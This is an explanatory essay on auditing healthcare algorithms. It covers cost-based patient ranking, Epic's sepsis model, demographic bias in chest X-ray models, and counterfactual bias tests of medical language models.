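To learn whether such failures happen in practice, researchers can audit a tool that hospitals already use. Hospitals keep the software's scores and records of what happened to patients afterward. Auditors take every score from a chosen period, link each patient to later diagnoses, test results, bills or deaths, and check whether patients with high scores did worse. They can also check whether patients with the same score had similar outcomes across groups.

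The calculations are simple, but the result depends heavily on what the auditors count as the outcome and which scores they include. Audits of a tool that ranked patients for extra care and another that warns of sepsis both show this.

### A care program that ranked patients by cost

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used tools, using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Auditors of commercial software usually see only its output, but this team also had the inputs and knew what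 the maker had trained the algorithm to predict, so they could trace the cause of what they found.

Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the program automatically. Primary care doctors considered whether to enroll other patients above the 55th percentile. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney disease than white patients with the same score.

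The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did this about equally well for Black and white patients, so an audit that used cost as the outcome would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, the following year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

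Sick people who cannot get care cost less, as Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms*. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance does not provide a ride to the clinic, time off work or a doctor the patient trusts. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they cost more in emergency visits and dialysis.

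Suppose two men each have four chronic conditions. The first sees two specialists, and his care will cost $12,000 next year. The second cannot leave work to see them, and his care will cost $10,200. An accurate cost forecast ranks the first man higher, and the second will rank as high only if he becomes ill enough to need more expensive care.

Black patients in the study had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more per year on average. The higher cost, taken alone, might wrongly suggest that they were getting plenty of care.

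Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to measure the racial gap in who qualified automatically. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, using the same method each time and changing only the label.

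| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, which then accounted for less of the next year's spending and more of that year's illness. The Black share was still well below the simulation's 46.5%, at least partly because the simulation swapped patients based on the conditions they turned out to have, which no one can know when making a forecast.

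The maker of the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The confirmation is strong evidence because it used a national set of patients and came from the company with the most reason to dispute the finding.

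Doctors could have partly corrected the disparity because they had a say in who enrolled. Of the patients who did enroll, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with a small correction, but the 0.9-point difference from random selection could easily be chance (P = 0.83).

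### Is this bias or a misaligned objective?

The algorithm had both a misaligned objective and a demographic bias. It predicted cost rather than illness, and because Black patients got less care for the same illness, that target produced the bias. Adding more Black patients to the training data would have made the cost forecasts more accurate but left the gap in place. The cost target probably also hurt white patients who struggled to get to a clinic, and an audit that compares only racial groups would miss them. A conflict between fairness criteria does not explain the gap, since Obermeyer and colleagues narrowed it by changing the target.

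Obermeyer and colleagues argue that programs like this one do not reduce costs across the board. They work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Avoidable cost would therefore be a better label than total cost, even for an insurer that cared only about money. Some people would still defend total cost as a reasonable target because the program was partly meant to save money. The maker was not unusual in choosing it, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

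None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the program. Some patients may be too ill for a nurse's help to make a difference, and the audit does not test this.

### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives, so a program that detected it before staff did would be very useful. Epic trained the first version of its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

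Sepsis has no single accepted definition, so developers have to choose a label. Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, one of the model's auditors, describes this in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. This label is a proxy that marks sepsis at the time a clinician noticed it and leaves out cases that everyone missed.

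Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2:00. The model appears to have given almost two hours' warning, but the doctor had suspected sepsis since noon. This is label leakage, in which the inputs already reflect the clinician's suspicion.

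In 2021, University of Michigan researchers audited Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Using a definition of sepsis close to the government's, they found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

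The audit also found 183 cases in which an alert might have made a difference, because the model flagged a patient with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains that "timely" means before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 for each such patient.

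Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the auditors had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

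Epic's point about the cut-off is weak. A score of 6 was within its recommended range, a higher cut-off would have missed more than the 67% of cases that this one missed, and the AUROC does not depend on a cut-off. Epic's point about tuning is better, because later versions that hospitals trained on their own patients did score higher. Epic could also fairly say that the 183 patients matter, although whether they justify 6,971 alerts depends on what else the staff could have done with the time. Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently and that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise, but he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

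### Counting only the scores that came before treatment

The 2021 figure may still have overstated the model's accuracy, since staff often suspect sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, stopping at an earlier point each time.

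| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same model, patients and definition of sepsis. A hospital could report an excellent AUROC of 0.87 by including scores from after patients developed sepsis. The model's scores from before staff had acted on any suspicion of sepsis ranked patients no better than guessing.

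Leakage explains only part of the fall in the Epic model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Prediction is also harder earlier in a stay, when fewer test results are available and a patient who will have sepsis tomorrow may look well today. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, and neither model could detect sepsis before doctors suspected it. If the simple model's drop of 0.09 reflects the harder task, leakage would account for about 0.06 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15.

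Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a similar timing problem in a different hospital system. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* audited version 1 across 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Version 2

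Epic released a rebuilt sepsis model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. Auditors identify suspected infections from orders for a culture and antibiotics in the patient's records. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own patients' data.

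*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) audited version 2 of the model across 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. To compare the sites, the team set each one's cut-off at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
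|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognized sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged scores per correct one, four-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

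Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 silently on the same patients, and it did worse than version 2 at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The most important improvement is that version 2's AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when the analysis counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture (the table's second row). When the model flagged a patient who had sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognizing the sepsis.

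At these cut-offs, between three-quarters and seven-eighths of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The four-hour figures look much worse because the model rescores every patient every 15 minutes. A patient whose score stays high for ten hours produces 40 flagged scores, so the 69 flagged scores for each correct one can come from fewer than 69 patients. Even so, a nurse who responds to a high score will rarely find a patient who will develop sepsis in the next four hours.

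The cut-offs also varied widely. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so using Emory's cut-off of 37 there would miss many more patients. The audit also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all cases in Michigan (last row of the table), so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all patients with sepsis there.

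By August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 health care organizations still used version 1.

### How definitions and counting change the score

Audit results differ partly because audits define sepsis differently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 as a silent trial, with its scores hidden from clinicians, on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system. They compared the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

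| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value at a balanced cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% |

Dutta and colleagues trained the model on Sepsis-3, but it ranked patients best under SEP-1, probably because SEP-1 relies on abnormal vital signs and blood results, which are also inputs to the model. Yet a smaller share of alerts was correct under SEP-1, because fewer patients met that definition. A vendor could therefore accurately quote the AUROC from one definition and the predictive value from another.

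Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test of version 1. Under Sepsis-3, excluding scores after the first culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC, but excluding those after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance did not significantly degrade before clinicians recognized sepsis, which fits the first result better than the second. Still, 0.75 is far above version 1's 0.47.

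The unit of analysis can affect an audit's results even more than the definition does. Suppose a patient's score is above the cut-off four times on Monday, when nothing happens, and four more times on Thursday, shortly before sepsis begins. Counting by patient gives one success, while counting by prediction gives four correct predictions and four false positives.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 of the sepsis model, without local tuning, both by patient and by prediction in 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by prediction, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24.

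Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, the audit uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excludes false alerts from earlier in the stay. For other patients, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but their median stay was only 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm.

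Wong and colleagues also measured accuracy per prediction and got higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.86 at four hours. Their sites had tuned the model, and the difference in method probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. This removes any credit the model might get for giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins.

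The right way to count depends on how the score is used. If a hospital uses it to put patients on a watchlist, staff need to know whether the model flags the right people at some point before they become septic. A nurse deciding whether to leave another patient to answer an alert needs to know how often an alert at that moment is right.

The choice also affects what to do about alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms had switched off later alerts, including some that would have come just before sepsis began.

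### What a subgroup audit can miss

Wong and colleagues checked version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its AUROC varied between groups mainly with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no group for which the model was disproportionately worse. This is reassuring, but groups with similar AUROCs can still have different results when a hospital applies one cut-off to everyone.

Tuttle and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity at a shared cut-off varied widely with age. Among patients under 34, it detected only 35% of sepsis cases, even though its AUROC of 0.87 was slightly above the overall figure. Among patients over 69, it detected 67% but also flagged about a third of those who never developed sepsis. The younger group had only 54 cases, so the 35% figure is imprecise, but the gap is large. Sensitivity differed little by race, at 63% for white patients and 60% for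 Black patients.

The way an audit labels sepsis cases can also hide bias. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. If doctors were slower to suspect sepsis in one group, some of that group's cases would never be recorded, and the audit would not penalize a model for missing the same patients. The care program's use of cost to measure illness hid some patients' illness in much the same way. Physicians reviewing charts might find cases that an automated definition misses.

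Bias can also enter through a measurement, before any algorithm is involved. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the reading. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with direct tests of arterial blood. When the oximeter showed an acceptable 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A deterioration score that uses these readings will treat some Black patients as healthier than they are. Auditors will miss this error if they take their outcome from the same oximeter, because it will affect both the score and the outcome they check it against.

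### Accuracy and the effect on patients

None of these audits measured whether the tool made patients better or worse off. An early alert helps a patient with sepsis only if someone sees it, believes it and treats the patient sooner than they otherwise would have. Wong and colleagues say they did not design their study to measure deaths. The only study Dutta and colleagues found that suggested better outcomes from Epic's model was a before-and-after comparison that identified patients from billing codes.

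The audits are not a reliable basis for calculating the alerts' benefit. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in mortality, and version 2 flagged patients up to seven hours before clinicians reacted. Multiplying these figures would assume that staff respond at once to an alert that is usually wrong, and that the delay causes the entire 4% increase. It would also ignore patients without sepsis who get unnecessary antibiotics because of a false alarm.

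The care-management audit has the same limit. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that sicker Black patients lost places in the program to healthier white patients, but they did not show what happened to the patients who lost places. The harm depends on how much the program helps, and for that they relied on earlier research.

A tool that performs poorly in an audit may still be useful. Version 1 ranked patients badly, but an alert might still have led to faster treatment for some of the 183 patients who received antibiotics late. An audit cannot measure how many, because it has no record of what the same staff would have done with or without the alert.

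When clinicians can see a tool's alerts, as they could at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the alerts can also inflate the tool's measured accuracy. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition that the alert is judged against. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores, but hidden scores cannot change care, so neither study could have measured a benefit or a harm.

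## Tests for demographic bias in image and language models

An audit can begin only after hospitals start using a tool. Researchers can test for demographic bias earlier by running a model on stored scans or written cases, with no clinician involved and no patient at risk. With scans, they compare the model's errors across groups of patients. With text, they can also change only the patient's demographic details in a case and check whether the model answers differently.

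### Why scan readers make unequal errors

A model has little chance to learn how disease looks in a group that supplies few of its training images. The pressure-sore tool trained mostly on light skin had this problem. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of studies from 2015 to 2019 in which the data for imaging AI came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 other states.

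Labels can be wrong more often for one group than another. The large public collections of chest X-rays contain too many images for experts to label by hand, so software extracts the labels from radiologists' old reports. If radiologists missed a disease more often in poor patients, more of those patients are wrongly labeled as healthy, and the model learns to miss the disease in them too. The remedy is a better label, as with the flawed cost label that Obermeyer and colleagues exposed. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* gives the example of knee X-rays, where models that learned to predict patients' pain offered a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain.

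A model can also learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no clinical connection to the disease. One pneumonia model learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, and COVID-19 models did the same. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, training rewards the model for using the hospital as a cue. This lowers the scores of sick patients at the hospital with less pneumonia. If that hospital serves most of a city's Hispanic patients, the model will miss more pneumonia in Hispanic patients.

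Age, sex or race can act as a shortcut in the same way. Suppose 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones at a hospital have an enlarged heart, and a faint shadow on the scan is four times as common in people with the condition as in those without it. For an older patient with the shadow, the odds of an enlarged heart are 3/7 × 4, a 63% chance. For a younger patient with the same shadow, they are 1/19 × 4, a 17% chance. A model that can tell age from the scan and flags anyone whose risk is above 30% will flag the older patient but not the younger one. Both risks are correct on average at this hospital, yet the model misses a larger share of the younger patients who have the condition.

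### Chest X-ray models from 2021 to 2024

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for demographic bias in models trained on three public collections totaling 707,626 images. They measured how often a model labeled an ill patient "no finding," which could delay that patient's care. In the largest collection, from a Boston hospital, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups.

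The models also made fewer false reports of disease in these groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since a model that was less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. However, a single cut-off can produce the same pattern when groups have different rates of disease, as in the enlarged-heart example. The study's figures partly fit this explanation. A "no finding" result tended to be more reliable for women and younger patients than for men and older ones, which the researchers attribute to differences in how common disease was. The models still missed a larger share of ill patients in the underserved groups, but the error rates alone cannot show how much of that came from biased labels.

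Women supplied 48% of the Boston images, so under-representation does not explain the gap between the sexes. The pattern also reversed in the smallest collection, from the National Institutes of Health, where men and patients over 80 fared worst, although the result for the over-80s comes from only 37 scans.

Medical scans contain traces of a patient's race that a model could use as a shortcut, although radiologists generally assumed they did not. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave only 0.55, and combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Predictions from one-ninth of an X-ray were usually almost as accurate as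 those from the whole image. The models also kept working after the researchers filtered the images until no anatomy was visible.

It is still unclear what these models detect. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) suggests that they detect differences in how staff take the X-ray, and reports that correcting for these differences reduces underdiagnosis bias. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a similar experiment with ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex remained accurate at other institutions, but predictions of race did not and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

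A disease model can encode race in its features without using it to make predictions. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays and compared how well each model's features predicted a patient's demographic group with how much the rate of missed illness differed between groups. Models that encoded group more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task. This is consistent with models using demographic information as a shortcut, but does not prove that they do.

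Several training methods largely fixed the problem at the home hospital. An ordinary model's rate of missing enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Researchers can give more weight in training to the group with the worst results, or penalize the model when its features reveal a patient's group. Both approaches closed the gap while keeping AUROC similar. For the "no finding" task, however, models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, a tradeoff that is mathematically expected.

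These corrections often failed at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared models' fairness at the hospital where they were trained with their fairness elsewhere, for 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic. In five combinations, models that were fairer at the training hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. One model trained on Stanford X-rays missed illness at almost the same rate in men and women there, but on the Boston X-rays that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

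Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' demographic groups led to smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gaps on the original hospital's data. According to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, also advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. Small hospitals will seldom have enough data to do this.

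### Newer models that combine images and text

Newer models for reading scans learn from images paired with radiologists' reports, without a fixed list of labels, so they can look for findings that nobody labeled. In principle this could reduce label bias, although the reports may contain the same omissions. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, against three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. The model matched or beat the radiologists at detecting three findings, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but its rate of missed disease varied more between demographic groups than theirs did.

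This comparison is useful because it sets the model against the care patients would otherwise get, but it is much less precise for small groups. X-rays of Black women make up 2.6% of the full Stanford collection, so a test set with the same mix would contain about 17 of them, and only some of those would show any one disease. In a larger test of 48 findings on Spanish X-rays, the rate of missed findings differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 findings.

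*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found a more favorable result for a model that drafts X-ray reports, with no statistically significant difference in quality by sex, age or race. But the average score was 1.13 for white women and 0.92 for non-white women (higher is better), so the test may have been too small to confirm a real gap. The score measures how closely a draft matches the radiologist's report, so it doesn't penalize a draft for repeating the radiologist's omissions.

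General-purpose models can also accept photographs of patients, which often reveal race, sex and age. *FairLens* (2026) tests eight such models with photographs of people and questions such as whether the person looks seriously ill. Some of its questions are less informative about bias. For example, when a model is told to name health concerns that a clinician might mistakenly perceive in the person, a stereotyped answer may only mean that the model followed the instruction.

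### Changing only the patient's identity

A counterfactual test changes a patient's demographic or social details, keeps every symptom and test result the same, and checks whether the model's output changes. For example, a language model might recommend a CT scan for Mrs. Dunne, 70, who is short of breath with a heart rate of 110. A tester then changes her to Mr. Dunne, or adds that she is Black, homeless or rich. If the model no longer recommends the scan, the new words caused the change, unless the difference is random variation. An audit of real patients cannot isolate the cause this way, because patients from different groups also differ in their illnesses and records.

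Omar and colleagues published a very large test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further testing for those described as low-income.

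Bias sometimes led the models to recommend more care. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that they recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation much more often for patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that LGBTQIA+ subgroups received mental health referrals six to seven times as often as other groups, and that the patterns appeared in all nine models. Unnecessary invasive procedures are dangerous, and a psychiatric referral can delay the search for a physical cause.

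*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same benchmark in 2026 to OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. Across 100 cases and 20 labels, the tool's advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent, but its advice on mental health screening varied with the patient's label. It recommended screening in 9% of responses when the case gave no identity, 22% to 24% when the patient was transgender, 47% when the patient was a Black transgender woman, and 78% to 87% when the patient was unhoused.

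Demographic bias appears in Chinese models as well as American ones. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that the biases varied with the model and the task. Qwen, for example, recommended less pain medication for women.

### Stereotypes in safety-trained models

Developers train language models to refuse openly racist requests. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stereotypes remained in ten models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and six sizes of Qwen3). In one task, the models had to assign words such as "compliant" and "resistant" to white or Black patients. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means every good word went to one group and every bad word to the other. The ten models averaged 0.61 across the race tests, and GPT-4o scored 0.997 on the patient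 test.

In a second task, the model wrote short profiles of two patients, one white and one Black, and then decided which was more likely to be "adherent" and which "resistant." Across all categories tested, including sex, religion and income, 66% of decisions followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

These results are good evidence that the stereotypes remain after safety training, but weak evidence about clinical advice. A model that has to call one of two patients resistant, with no real facts about either, has little except the stereotype to base its choice on. In some categories, the associations also did not appear in the models' decisions. GPT-4o had the maximum association score for health insurance, but its decisions slightly favored the opposite association.

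Jia and colleagues report odds ratios that were all below 1, which means that stronger associations went with fewer stereotyped decisions. They nevertheless conclude that stronger associations predicted discriminatory decisions. They suggest that obvious bias triggers the models' safety training while subtler bias gets past it. That is possible, but the odds ratios do not support the idea that stereotyped associations lead directly to harmful advice.

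### Counterfactual fragility

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Two, OpenBioLLM 8B and MedGemma 27B, are built for medicine, while MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.7 Flash are general-purpose. The researchers asked each question on its own and with each of six descriptions in front of it, such as "A 45-year-old Black male." The answers with and without a description differed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%.

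The two medical models had the lowest and highest rates of changed answers, at 16% for MedGemma and 59% for OpenBioLLM. The six models' rates average 36%, but the paper reports an overall rate of 20.3%. The two figures should match because each model had the same number of comparisons. Either the paper counts the models' rates differently from the overall rate, or one of the figures is wrong.

The study also tested whether the models could identify which facts an answer depended on. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. For example, changing a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms raises the right starting dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Only 25% of the 900 attempts succeeded, a weakness the study calls counterfactual fragility. DeepSeek answered 82% of the original questions correctly but succeeded at this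 task only 10% of the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether models with a poor grasp of the relevant facts react more to irrelevant ones. MedGemma did best on both tests, but DeepSeek did worst at changing cases and had the second-lowest rate of changed answers.

The descriptions could also contradict the questions. The software gave many patients an age of 45 without checking it against the question, so one prompt described the same patient as both a 45-year-old white man and a 25-year-old woman. When a prompt contradicts itself like this, the contradiction may be why the answer changes.

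### How much of the change is random

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B the other 10%. Two runs on identical text will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Deb Purkayastha and colleagues ran the six models with this randomness on and did not report how often answers changed when the text stayed the same. An unknown share of the 20.3% they reported is therefore due to this randomness.

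Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, measured random variation in models' urgency scores as well as the effect of swapping a patient's gender and name. They took 9,346 cases from the emergency records of a Boston hospital, added invented first names because the records had none, and made a second version of each case with the gender and name swapped. Five models then scored every case on the five-level urgency scale that US nurses use. The share of pairs in which the score changed ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Gemini-3-Flash changed its score in 11.7% of pairs, compared with 0.4% when it scored the same text again, so very little of its change was random.

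Even when a model's ratings really do change in response to the text, they show bias against one sex only if the changes go mostly one way. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it rated the male version as less urgent. For Gemini the ratio was 1.34, with the female version rated less urgent in about 6.7% of pairs and the male version in 5.0%. For Nemotron it was 0.92, or about 21% and 23% of pairs. Nemotron's ratings therefore differed between the two versions nearly four times as often as Gemini's, but the net disadvantage to one sex was just under 2 percentage points in both models, against women in Gemini and against men in Nemotron.

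A hospital should care about both results, because the net figure measures unfairness between the sexes and the total measures how often an irrelevant detail changes a patient's place in the queue. Random changes tend to cancel out when researchers compare rates over many cases, so noise is not a plausible explanation for the gap between 9% and 78% in OpenEvidence's screening advice.

### When a different answer is justified

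Some answers should change with a patient's demographics. A homeless patient may need a different discharge plan because he has nowhere to keep his insulin cold. A 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man would not need. For this reason, Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy-related cases and 22 others linked to one sex. In 2024, Yang and colleagues argued similarly that when sex is a cause of disease, as in breast cancer, a model reading scans should rely on it as much as its true effect warrants.

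Racial bias is harder to test for, because medicine has a history of false claims about race. *Same child, different risk* cites research in which four commercial language models repeated debunked race-based medical claims. A model that changes its answer when the patient's race changes can therefore give a false reason that sounds clinical. The best check is to use clinicians' judgment or guidelines to set the right answer for each version of a case before the test. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues instead had GPT-4o mini, one of the six models they were testing, judge whether explanations contained stereotypes, and no clinician checked its judgments.

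OpenEvidence's results probably include both kinds of change. Mental illness is common among homeless people, so some extra screening is defensible, though perhaps not in four out of five emergency visits. It is much harder to think of a medical reason why a transgender woman should need screening about twice as often if she is Black.

A model can give the same answer to both versions of a case and still be unfair. Suppose it treats tiredness and nausea as minor in everyone. Changing the patient's sex does not change its answer, so it passes the test. But if women having heart attacks report these symptoms more often than men do, the model will miss more heart attacks in women. Finding that error requires checking the model's answers against real outcomes for each group.

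### From written cases to real records

Tests that use vignettes could exaggerate how much a patient's identity affects a model's answers. A vignette usually states that identity in its first line, while a real record may mention it once in several pages and may omit details such as income. The tests could also understate the effect, because clinicians write differently about patients from different groups. If a doctor recorded a woman's chest pain as anxiety, changing "she" to "he" would leave the word "anxiety" in place.

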